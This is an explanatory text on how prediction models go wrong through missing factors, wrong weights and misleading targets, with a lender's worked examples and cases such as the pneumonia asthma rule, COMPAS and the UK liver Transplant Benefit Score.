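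One method produced readable if-then rules, one of which gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original project, describes this rule, which isn't in the 1997 paper. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so, according to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. The data did not include the treatment, so the models attributed its effect to asthma.

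In a version of the lender's problem, a missing factor reverses the sign of a weight. Suppose staff give each borrower one unit of extra attention per unit of debt, with some variation unrelated to debt or savings. Each unit of attention cuts the loss by 4, but nobody records it. The fitted weight of debt is then 3 + (−4)(1) = −1, so high debt appears to make a loan safer. If the lender concluded that indebted borrowers needed no attention and withdrew it, each further unit of debt would raise losses by 3.

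A held-out test could not have revealed the problem with the asthma rule, because asthmatics in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set, and the rule was correct about them. It would have become dangerous once a hospital used it to send asthmatics home, without the treatment that made it true. Cooper and colleagues state that their project depended on the assumption that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), who worked on the rule-learning method, list the same assumption as a limitation in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. All their patients were inpatients, so they had no data to test it.

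The explanation is plausible, but it began as the doctors' interpretation of a surprising pattern. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the project's doctors judged that the rule was probably a true pattern and that most asthmatics had probably been admitted at once. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner. The difference matters for repairing the model because a patient who arrives early may be at lower risk even at home, whereas the benefit of intensive care disappears if the hospital sends the patient away. Without records of timing and treatment, nobody can tell how much of asthma's apparent benefit came from early arrival and how much from intensive care.

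The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which scored an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still judged them too risky for patients. It could have dealt with asthma, for example by deleting that factor, but it could not find out what similar patterns the networks had learned. Logistic regression had also given asthma a protective weight, but the team could simply change that weight.

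Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of model to the same 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate curve for each factor, plus a few curves for pairs of factors, so a doctor can inspect every one. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. The model again rated asthma as protective, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, and recommend investigating before changing the curves.

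Their repair is to set the asthma curve to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Setting it to zero is safer than deleting asthma and refitting, because refitting can move the effect onto correlated factors in the data, such as wheezing. Redrawing it requires a figure from outside the data for how much asthma raises the risk of an untreated patient. For Cooper and colleagues, the ideal source would be a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, but such a trial would be unethical because some severely ill patients would end up at home. They planned instead to use records of patients whom doctors had treated in either setting and to predict the outcome separately for each setting. That would help, although doctors choose the setting partly for reasons that are not recorded.

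In the lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model correct for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatics will die given the care they usually get. The same distinction applies to the weights of 4 and 3 for debt.

### Thousands of factors and poor predictions

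The lender knows which factor it lacks. Salganik and colleagues (2020) organised a large test of a harder case, in which researchers had thousands of factors and didn't know what was missing. The Fragile Families Challenge used a study that had interviewed more than 4,200 American families six times over 15 years. Teams had data up to the time the children were 9 and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, a measure of perseverance, and whether the household had suffered material hardship.

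*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that all 160 submitted models, from conventional statistics to machine learning, performed poorly. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), which proposes a similar challenge for predicting who will have children, reports that the best models were only slightly better than predicting the average of the training data for everyone. It argues that because so many teams took part, the result probably reflects the limits of the dataset rather than those of one method or one group's skill.

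*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) applies one common procedure to hundreds of outcomes, and the models predict them poorly. This removes much of the doubt about whether the six outcomes were an unlucky choice.

The causes remain in dispute. The survey may have omitted important facts because the theories of child development behind its questions were incomplete. A few thousand families may be too few for machine learning to find the patterns. Or the outcomes may be inherently unpredictable, which Hardt and Recht connect with the six-year gap. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) also emphasises the gap, during which many shocks occur that no earlier interview could have recorded. For example, a survey at age 9 cannot record that a parent loses a job when the child is 12.

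To look for the missing facts, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the study's families, whom they selected with the help of the Challenge's results. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) describes the 114 interviews, which were meant to find sources of two kinds of error. Learning error is the gap between a fitted model and the best possible model with the same factors. Irreducible error is the error that remains. Lundberg and colleagues use this second term more broadly than the definition given earlier, to include facts that the survey could have recorded but didn't, facts it recorded badly, and events after the data ended. They conclude that people should expect poor predictions for many life outcomes, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

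Interviews can suggest factors that no survey designer thought of, but they can't establish how much accuracy those factors would add. A mother who knows that her son failed at school can usually name a reason, but other children with the same difficulty may have done well. The reason she gives improves predictions only if it helps distinguish, in advance, children who will fail from those who will do well. Researchers can test this by adding the question to the survey and comparing the model's errors on new families with and without the answers.

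### What a person may know that the model does not

People who make decisions alongside a model often have facts that it lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. A broken leg is too rare for the formula to have a weight for it, but its effect is obvious without data.

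Meehl did not think "broken legs" (decisive facts that the formula lacks) justified frequent overrides, because people see them where there are none. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 loan applicants have a decisive fact missing from their records. A loan officer who spots all 20 but also overrides the formula for 10% of the others makes 118 overrides, of which only 17% are justified. Whether the officer should be allowed to override depends on the proportion of overrides that are justified and on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

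An officer's accuracy also doesn't show whether the officer has extra information. Suppose two applicants both have D = 1, but one has savings of 1 and an expected loss of 1, and the other has savings of −1 and an expected loss of 5. The debt-only model predicts 4 for both. An officer who has seen their savings but is too pessimistic predicts 6 and 8. The officer's squared errors against the expected losses total 25 + 9 = 34, and the model's total 9 + 1 = 10. Swapping the officer's two predictions would raise the officer's total to 49 + 1 = 50. The officer ranked the applicants correctly, which no one could do reliably from debt alone.

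Alur and colleagues (2023) turn this idea into a statistical test in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. The test pairs cases with the same or nearly the same recorded factors, then repeatedly swaps the human predictions within randomly chosen pairs. If the human has no information beyond those factors, the swapped predictions should be about as accurate as the originals. If the originals are more accurate than almost all the swapped versions, the human probably has additional information. Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The decisions appeared to contain information that a standard risk score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors.

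This is a reason to combine the doctor's judgment with the model, for example by adding it as another factor. In a later paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), Alur and colleagues look for groups of cases that every model in some class treats as alike and check whether human judgment predicts outcomes within each group. In an X-ray task, algorithms beat radiologists on average, but for some groups of patients the radiologists' readings still improved the predictions.

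The test has limits. If paired cases differ slightly in their recorded factors, a person may do better than chance by using those differences alone. The decision can also affect the outcome, since admitting a patient changes what happens next. A positive result also doesn't identify the extra information, which could be a patient's pallor, a remark by a relative or something the law forbids the doctor to consider.

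Fagan and Levmore (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Rules, Standards, and Judicial Discretion*, argue that lawmakers should trust models less and leave more to discretion where omitted variables are likely. They also argue that a human and a model together can do better than the model alone, which fits the evidence from Alur and colleagues. The argument for discretion also requires that the judge can observe the omitted variable and weighs it sensibly, but some variables, such as whether a defendant will lose a job next month, are as hidden from the judge as from the model.

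Human knowledge can also help before deployment. Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, give the example of a model that predicts heart disease partly from obesity. It could fail at a clinic full of smokers, who tend to be thinner and have more heart disease. Even if the data don't record smoking, a person who sees a thin patient with heart disease may guess that the patient smokes. Srivastava and colleagues therefore asked people to suggest additional possible reasons for each training case's outcome, and trained models to do well even if the mix of those reasons changed. Accuracy improved by 5 to 10% on images of rotated digits and by 1.5 to 5% on records of New York police stops. People need to know the outcome to make these guesses, so the guesses are available only for training cases. The deployed model still lacks the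 factor, but it relies less on correlations that depend on that factor.

### Leaving out race and sex

Some organisations deliberately omit a predictive factor. In medicine, the most disputed such factor is race, which many clinical formulas have used alongside laboratory results and medical history.

Suppose, for example, that an unrecorded exposure raises patients' risk of a disease by 10 percentage points, and that 60% of group A but only 20% of group B have had it. The groups are equally large and otherwise alike. A model without the group label adds 4 points to everyone's risk, which is on average 2 too few for group A and 2 too many for group B. A model with the label adds 6 points for group A and 2 for group B, which is right on average for both groups. But it is wrong about every individual, because the correct addition is 10 points for people who were exposed and 0 for those who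 weren't. The mean squared error is 24 squared points without the label, 20 with it, and 0 if the clinic records the exposure and the model uses it.

Supporters of including race cite the first comparison. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor and colleagues (2023) found that omitting race and ethnicity made their model less fair on several measures, which could lead to worse care for minority patients. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) found a reason to include race that is unrelated to biology. They found that a recorded family history of colorectal cancer predicted the disease less well for Black participants than for white ones, and attributed this to less complete records. A model without race gave family history the same weight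 for both groups and selected fewer Black participants as high-risk than a model that included race.

Opponents point to what the label stands for and how doctors use the result. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) lists formulas whose race adjustments could direct care away from Black patients. One formula estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a previous caesarean, and gave lower estimates for Black and Hispanic women. If past success rates were lower partly because those women received worse care, the formula repeated the asthma error in the opposite direction by attributing the effect of treatment to the patient. A doctor who followed it might then recommend another caesarean to a woman who didn't need one.

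Estimates of kidney function show how the dispute can sometimes be resolved. Doctors calculate them from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and for years the standard US equations gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. A higher estimate can delay specialist care and a place on the transplant list. Defenders replied that, in the studies behind the equations, Black participants had better kidney function on average at a given creatinine level. In 2021, a task force of the two main US kidney organisations recommended an equation without race. Inker and colleagues (2021), who developed the equation, found that it underestimated kidney function in Black participants and overestimated it in others. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the estimates more accurate and reduced the difference between the groups. As in the made-up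 example, measuring something closer to the missing cause worked better than keeping or dropping race.

The new kidney equations still use sex, and formulas for heart disease risk usually treat men and women separately, with much less controversy. The defendant in *Loomis* challenged the use of sex in criminal justice, but omitting it also causes errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) report in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that women in Broward County, Florida, reoffended less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk of reoffending.

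The evidence therefore doesn't support a single rule about including race in all models. Omitting race made predictions less accurate for minority patients in the cancer studies, where a high score leads to more care. Including it in the childbirth formula risked making past disadvantages permanent. Before deciding whether to include race, an organisation needs to know whether a high score helps or harms the patient, whether the group difference reflects past treatment, and whether it could record the underlying cause instead.

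### When more factors stop helping

A new factor improves predictions only if it adds information that the existing factors lack, and only if there are enough past cases to estimate its weight. The formula for the cost of estimating weights from the previous section gives the break-even point. If the new factor has a true weight of β, a variance of 1 and no correlation with the others, including it lowers the expected error when

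$$\beta^2 > \frac{\sigma^2}{n-p-1},$$

with the same symbols as before and the new factor counted in p. For the lender, which has two factors already, the weight must exceed 0.5 with 20 past loans and 0.14 with 200. If the new factor is correlated with the old ones, β² must be multiplied by the share of its variance that they don't predict. For savings that product is 4 × 0.75 = 3, so savings are worth including even with 20 loans.

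The pneumonia study shows that the gains from adding factors can shrink quickly. Seven of its models used between 6 and 46 factors. Cooper and colleagues set each model to label a given share of patients, from 10% to 60%, as likely survivors, and counted how many of those patients died. At every share the models could reach, their error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues also trained a neural network on larger and larger samples, and its error stopped falling noticeably after about 3,000 patients.

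The exception was the model with only six factors. The smallest group it could label as likely survivors was 36% of patients, which Cooper and colleagues attributed to the model not including age. It matched the others on larger groups, but it couldn't pick out the small group at lowest risk, whom a cautious hospital would send home first. A factor that barely reduces error by one measure can still be essential for a particular decision.

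### Missing factor or chance?

Two borrowers with identical records and different losses don't show whether the model lacks a factor, because luck could also cause the difference. Repeated outcomes for the same person can help distinguish the two. Suppose many borrowers each take out two loans, with the same debt and savings both times but independent luck. Under the debt-only model, the misses on the two loans have a covariance of 3 (the average product of their deviations from their means), which is exactly the error due to missing savings. The other 4 points of error come from luck, which differs between the loans. With savings in the model, the covariance is zero.

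The method works even when nobody knows what the missing factor is, and it can be extended to members of one household or customers of one branch. However, a factor that changes between the two loans looks like luck, so the covariance can understate what is missing. The method also counts a borrower's illness as a missing factor if it affects both loans, even if nobody could have known about it when granting them.

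When a learning curve is flat, like the one for pneumonia, adding cases no longer lowers the error, so a shortage of cases is probably not the problem, at least for that type of model. The remaining error must then come from luck, missing factors or a formula of the wrong shape. The lender can test for a wrong shape by trying a more flexible model. To tell luck from missing factors, the lender needs repeated outcomes, a person whose judgments pass the swap test, or a new factor that lowers the error on fresh loans.

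## When the right factors get the wrong weights

A lender that records every relevant factor can still predict badly if its formula gives debt or savings too much or too little weight. Earlier sections described how a weight can absorb the effect of a missing factor or become wrong when the equation changes. A weight can also be wrong when no factor is missing and the equation is stable.

Suppose the formula's weights differ from the correct ones by d₁ for debt and d₂ for savings. Every prediction is then off by a further d₁D + d₂S, and the average square of that amount is the extra error:

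$$E(d_1D+d_2S)^2 = d_1^2\,\mathrm{Var}(D)+d_2^2\,\mathrm{Var}(S)+2d_1d_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(D,S).$$

The covariance of debt and savings equals their correlation, −0.5, because both have variance 1. For any number of factors, the same sum is written

$$d'\Sigma d,$$

where d is the list of weight errors and Σ is a square table with each factor's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. For the lender it comes to d₁² + d₂² − d₁d₂, which matches the error formula from the first example. The last column of the table assumes bell curves and the usual cut-off of 4.

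| Weights of debt and savings | Weight errors | Mean squared error | Correlation with the correct predictions | Applicants on the wrong side of the cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, −2 | 0, 0 | 4 | 1 | 0% |
| 2, −2 | −1, 0 | 5 | 0.993 | 5.6% |
| 4, −1 | 1, 1 | 5 | 0.976 | 4.8% |
| 4, −3 | 1, −1 | 7 | 0.999 | 7.6% |

Suppose the correct formula is 3D − 2S, where D is debt and S is savings. The formula 4D − S has two wrong weights, but its overall error is the same as that of 2D − 2S, which has only one wrong weight. The two mistakes in 4D − S add D + S to each prediction, and they partly cancel because high debt usually goes with low savings. The two mistakes in 4D − 3S add D − S, so they usually push the prediction in the same direction.

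Yet 4D − 3S ranks applicants almost perfectly. Its predictions are just too spread out, by a factor of about 1.4. A lender that funded the best 100 applicants each month would fund almost the same people, but one with a fixed cut-off of 4 would refuse 26% of applicants instead of 18%.

### How weights go wrong

The simplest cause is a shortage of past cases. The fitted weight of debt typically differs from its true value of 3 by about 0.58 with 20 loans, and by about 0.05 with 2,000. If debt and savings had a correlation of −0.9, the typical error with 20 loans would double to about 1.15, because few applicants would have both high debt and high savings, the combination needed to separate the two effects. The average error on new loans would still be about 4.7, since the errors in the two weights would mostly cancel.

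More cases don't help if the sample is unrepresentative. Suppose the lender has lost the file of every old loan with an above-average loss. If all the quantities follow bell curves, fitting the remaining files gives weights of about 2.3 and −1.5, however many files remain. The formula also predicts $140 too little for an average applicant, and its error over all loans is about 7. If the lender had instead lost the files of all high-debt applicants, the remaining files would still give 3 and −2, only less precisely, because the true equation is a straight line.

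A single weight can also be an average over groups that need different weights. If the weight of debt should be 3 for 90% of applicants and 5 for the other 10%, and the groups are otherwise alike, one formula for everyone gives debt a weight of 3.2. The mean squared error is 4.04 in the large group and 7.24 in the small one, but only 4.36 overall, so the small group's larger error is easy to miss. If the lender doesn't record which group an applicant belongs to, group membership is a missing factor. If the lender does record it, adding the group as one more term won't help, because that term can only raise or lower all of a group's predictions by the same amount. The formula needs an interaction, a term that multiplies debt by group membership so that the weight of debt can differ between groups.

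Two ordinary factors can interact as well. If the true equation also contained the term −DS, each unit of savings would cut the loss by 4 for an applicant with D = 2 and not at all for one with D = −2. A formula without the interaction would still have weights of 3 and −2, which are right on average, but its error would be 5.25.

Sometimes the analyst distorts the weights on purpose. Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights, usually a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights, to the quantity that fitting minimises. With unlimited loans and λ = 0.1, the lender's weights shrink to 2.76 and −1.93, and the error is 4.08. With λ = 1, they shrink to 1.67 and −1.33, and the error is 7.11.

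The reason to accept this distortion is that it makes the weights depend less on chance. Gruber and colleagues write out the standard division of the expected error for cases with factor values x, averaged over all the training samples the lender might have drawn:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat y\mid x)+\mathrm{bias}(\hat y\mid x)^2.$$

Here ŷ is the prediction. The second term is how much the prediction varies from one training sample to another, and the bias is the gap between the average prediction over those samples and the correct figure. A penalty lowers the second term and raises the third, so it helps when data are scarce. Adding interactions usually raises the second term and lowers the third.

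Gruber and colleagues argue that a flexible model with plenty of data can still have some of these problems, even though it can copy any equation, because the data may omit relevant factors or measure them with error.

### Noisy measurements

In an earlier example, when the lender recorded debt with an independent error of variance 1, the best weights in its formula moved from 3 and −2 to about 1.29 and −2.86.

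When debt is the only factor, noise in the records halves its best weight from 4 to 2, because recorded debt has a variance of 2, half of it real and half noise. Statisticians call this attenuation. The reliability ratio is the real share of the variance, here 0.5.

With savings in the formula, recorded debt is useful only for what savings don't already reveal. That part of true debt has a variance of 0.75, and the noise still has a variance of 1, so

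$$a = 3\times\frac{0.75}{0.75+1}\approx 1.29.$$

The remaining 1.71 of debt's weight has to go somewhere. Savings predict debt with a slope of −0.5, so the best formula moves −0.5 × 1.71 ≈ −0.86 onto savings:

$$b = -2-0.86 = -2.86.$$

The error is 7.86. Noise in one factor has therefore changed the weights of both and made savings look more important than they are. If savings had no effect on losses, the formula would still give them a weight of −0.86.

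A lender that used weights of 3 and −2 despite the noise would also multiply the recording error by 3, and its error would be 13. The fitted weights become wrong only when the records improve. If a lender using the fitted weights starts verifying debts but keeps the old formula, its error falls from 7.86 to 6.20, whereas refitting would bring it down to 4. An organisation that buys better measuring equipment therefore has to refit its model to get the full benefit.

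The lender can recover the weight of true debt, perhaps to estimate the effect of paying off a debt, by recording some debts twice with independent errors. The covariance of the two records estimates the variance of true debt, and hence the reliability ratio. If debt is the only factor, dividing its fitted weight by that ratio removes the attenuation, but if there are several factors, the lender has to correct all the weights together.

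### When exact weights hardly matter

A long line of psychological research suggests that people worry too much about weights. The statistician Howard Wainer argued this in 1976 in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models: It Don't Make No Nevermind*. He proposed putting all the factors on the same scale, reversing them where necessary so that a higher value always predicts a higher outcome, and giving them equal weights.

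For the lender, the best formula of this kind is 2.5D − 2.5S. Each weight is wrong by half a unit, but the mistakes partly cancel, and the error is 4.25. The formula's predictions correlate at 0.993 with the correct ones, and it puts only about 2.4% of applicants on the wrong side of the cut-off.

Equal weights can predict better than fitted ones. If the lender fixes the formula as a multiple of D − S, it estimates only that multiple and a constant, so chance has less influence. With 10 past loans, the average error on new loans is about 5.3 for equal weights and 5.9 for separately fitted weights. The average errors are equal at 20 loans, and with more than 20 the fitted weights have the smaller error.

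Robyn Dawes compared equal weights with regression weights on real data in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Equal weights predicted university staff's later ratings of graduate students with a correlation of 0.48, against 0.38 for regression weights tested on fresh cases. But regression weights were better at distinguishing neurosis from psychosis using a personality test, with a correlation of 0.46 against 0.34 for equal weights. That dataset covered more than 800 patients, enough to estimate the weights well. Dawes thought the important part was choosing the factors and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and that experts are good at this even when they combine the factors badly.

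So the method's accuracy depends on choosing the right factors and getting their directions right. If the lender believed that savings raise losses and used a multiple of D + S, the error would be at least 22.75, barely better than the 23 from predicting an average loss for everyone. Adding an irrelevant factor, such as the last digit of the application number, with the same weight as debt and savings would raise the lowest possible error from 4.25 to 8.94.

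The error from equal weights also depends on how the factors are correlated. Equal weights add only 0.25 to the lender's error because applicants with more debt tend to have less savings, so the two warning signs usually appear together. If debt and savings had a correlation of +0.5, equal weights would add 0.75. If one factor matters far more than the rest, no equal weighting can come close to the right formula.

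Wainer's argument is about average accuracy. The formula 2.5D − 2.5S predicts too little for applicants with high debt and high savings, and too much for those with low debt and low savings. The first group is rare among the lender's applicants, but someone in the second can be refused a loan because of the error.

### Two factors against COMPAS

Dressel and Farid (2018) reported the best-known modern result of this kind in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*. They studied COMPAS, the commercial risk score at issue in *Loomis*, using records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. In about 65% of cases, COMPAS correctly predicted whether a defendant would be rearrested within two years. A logistic regression with only two factors, age and number of previous convictions, was right in about 67%. About 45% of the defendants were rearrested, so predicting that no one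 would be rearrested would have been right about 55% of the time.

Dressel and Farid contrasted their two factors with the 137 items in the COMPAS questionnaire. Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, replied that most of those items serve to plan services for offenders and that the risk score has only six inputs. If so, the result is less striking, because six inputs offer much less scope than 137 for improving on two factors. The simple formula also had an advantage because Dressel and Farid fitted it to records from the county where they tested it. The percentage of correct predictions measures performance at a single cut-off, whereas COMPAS gives courts a score from 1 to 10.

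Still, none of these points shows that the other inputs add accuracy in Broward County. The simplest explanation is that age and criminal record account for most of what can be predicted about rearrest, so any formula that gives both sensible weights will be about equally accurate.

Dressel and Farid also found that people recruited online, with no legal training, did about as well as COMPAS after reading a short description of each defendant. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got a similar result under the same conditions. But the original participants learned after each answer whether it was right, which judges do not. Without that feedback, or with longer and more realistic descriptions, the algorithms did better than the people. Exact weights may matter little with two strong factors, but a person given ten factors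 has more chances to weigh them badly.

### Equal accuracy, different decisions

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about individuals. The formulas 2D − 2S and 4D − S both have an error of 5. For an applicant with D = 1.5 and S = 1, the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 5. With a cut-off of 4, the applicant gets a loan under only one of the formulas. If D and S follow bell curves, the formulas disagree about roughly one applicant in 12 at that cut-off.

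Many other formulas do as well. Any pair of weights for which d'Σd is at most 1 has an error of 5 or less, and among those pairs the weight of debt ranges from about 1.8 to 4.2. If debt and savings had a correlation of −0.9, the weight of debt would range from 0.7 to 5.3, and at the upper end savings would have almost no weight.

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently in use. They trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting coefficients and the order of the training cases. They then ran stress tests, which use data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. For example,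 networks that detected eye disease almost equally well on an ordinary test set varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, so the ordinary test could not show which network to prefer.

The data here only partly determine the weights, and the rest depends on chance, unlike the shortcut in the branch example, where one identifiable factor stopped predicting the outcome. A good score on a held-out test doesn't rule out either fault.

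In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) proposed two measures of how the choice between similarly accurate models affects individuals. Both compare the most accurate model with others whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of it. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one of these other models. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions could change if the organisation switched to a single one of them. On the Broward County records, with a margin of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%.

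Those figures are worst cases because they come from searching for the competing model that disagrees most. But large disagreements also arise without such a search, as among the ovarian cancer models described earlier.

Researchers disagree about how organisations should choose among equally accurate models. One proposal is that a lender, for example, could pick the model that refuses the fewest people from a disadvantaged group. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) doubt how much this can achieve. They point out that when there are more qualified candidates than places, many different selections would be equally good, but the available models may produce only a few of them. For instance, all the models may have learned the same bias from the data, and so rate the same qualified people as risky.

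Averaging the models or choosing among them at random would avoid reliance on one arbitrary choice, but random choice is unlikely to be popular. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed members of the public for *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*. Respondents strongly opposed both randomising outcomes across good models and using one model while ignoring the others.

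### The UK liver score

The weights in a medical formula can decide who gets an organ. Since March 2018, the UK has offered most livers from brain-dead donors to named patients on a national list. Patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer are ranked by their Transplant Benefit Score (TBS). Before then, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its patients by estimated need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*).

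Allen and colleagues describe two statistical models built from the national transplant registry, one for survival on the waiting list and one for survival after a transplant. The TBS is the second prediction minus the first. It counts survival only up to five years and uses seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient. An error in either prediction changes the score by the same amount, so a weight that makes a patient look safer on the waiting list reduces that patient's chance of getting a liver.

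In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) simulated patients with chronic liver disease and then added cancer to their records. This made the patients less likely to be offered a liver, because the formula's weight for cancer led it to predict that cancer improves survival without a transplant. The researchers report a relative effect of 2.08 for a small tumour and 1.49 for a large one. In the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the TBS, and they were 58% more likely than other patients to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated.

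Narayanan, Wang and colleagues suggest how this happened in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, using different data sources. If the cancer patients were younger or healthier in other ways, the cancer model could predict longer survival for reasons unrelated to cancer. No single coefficient looked wrong, so the fault showed only when someone ran both models on the same patient. The error resembles the asthma rule, but hospitals were already using this score.

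Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. A reader commenting under the article by Narayanan and colleagues summarises two points from this defence: young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and deaths on the waiting list fell under the new scheme. The first point could explain why cancer patients live longer on the list on average, but it is a weaker defence of the simulated result, which changed each patient only by adding cancer. However, the 58% figure doesn't measure the danger of cancer alone, because patients who receive few offers also have more time to deteriorate.

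The dispute over age is harder to settle. In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) calculated scores from the records of 1,808 patients at the Scottish transplant unit. By the usual measures, patients aged 60 or over were as ill as those aged 25 to 49, but the two groups' scores differed greatly.

| Median for each age group | 60 and over | 25 to 49 |
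| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD score) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days of survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Predicted days of survival after a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

Almost all of the difference comes from the predictions for patients who stay on the waiting list. The predictions after a transplant are nearly the same for both groups, partly because the five-year limit leaves out the extra decades that a young patient might gain. Attia and colleagues found that some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer before they were ill enough to qualify for a transplant, while many younger patients had to become severely ill to score as high.

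This could mean that age has the wrong weight, or that it has the right weight for the wrong target. Attia and colleagues suspect some of both, saying that biases in the waiting-list data and the short follow-up may each limit the predictions' accuracy. They also report that death rates on the list became equal across ages after the scheme began. That is some evidence that age has about the right weight for predicting who will die soon, in which case the main fault is the five-year limit.

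BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that younger patients wait an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. According to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*, which relays the BBC's figures, the gap was already about 40 days before 2018. The score therefore seems to have widened an existing gap, although the simultaneous move from regional to national lists may also have contributed.

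NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, has since changed some weights. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) records that new estimates replaced the old ones in October 2022. Narayanan and colleagues say this revision corrected the bias against cancer patients but did not change how the scheme treats age. In May 2023, NHS Blood and Transplant also set the weight of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, although that factor had been statistically significant. Caruana and colleagues recommended the same kind of manual correction for asthma.

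The review's figures do not isolate the effect of the weights. Depending on the year, 6% to 12% of adult patients under the new scheme died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before it. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the score saves more lives than the old system, but suspect the gain comes from assessing need better and sharing organs nationally. The predicted survival after a transplant varies too little between patients to affect the ranking much.

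PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) says the weight of each variable in the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) is unclear and asks for peer review of the algorithm. Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC) is a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties.

A committee has since reviewed the whole scheme. PSC Support responded to the committee's draft report in *NLOS*, a statement of September 2025. The charity supports the committee's recommendations that a revised score should not use age as an unadjusted variable, should measure need more broadly than by the risk of death, and should come with a calculator and a right of appeal. It also objects that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect.

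In December 2025, Manas announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe co-wrote both critical studies by Attia and colleagues. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's web page *National Liver Offering Scheme* still described the TBS as the scoring system in use.

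## Errors in the target, the labels and the cut-off

A model can use the right factors with the right weights, in a world that hasn't changed, and still lead to bad decisions. The organisation may have chosen a target that differs from its aim, trained the model on misleading labels (the recorded outcomes of past cases), or put the cut-off in the wrong place. For example, if the main fault in the UK liver score is its five-year limit on survival, refitting the weights won't fix it, because the limit is part of the target its designers chose.

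### Predicting cost instead of illness

US health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and often use commercial scores to find these patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score. The researchers had access to its inputs, its target and the patients' later health, which outside researchers rarely get. The score does not use race. It predicts a patient's total medical costs in the next year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs.

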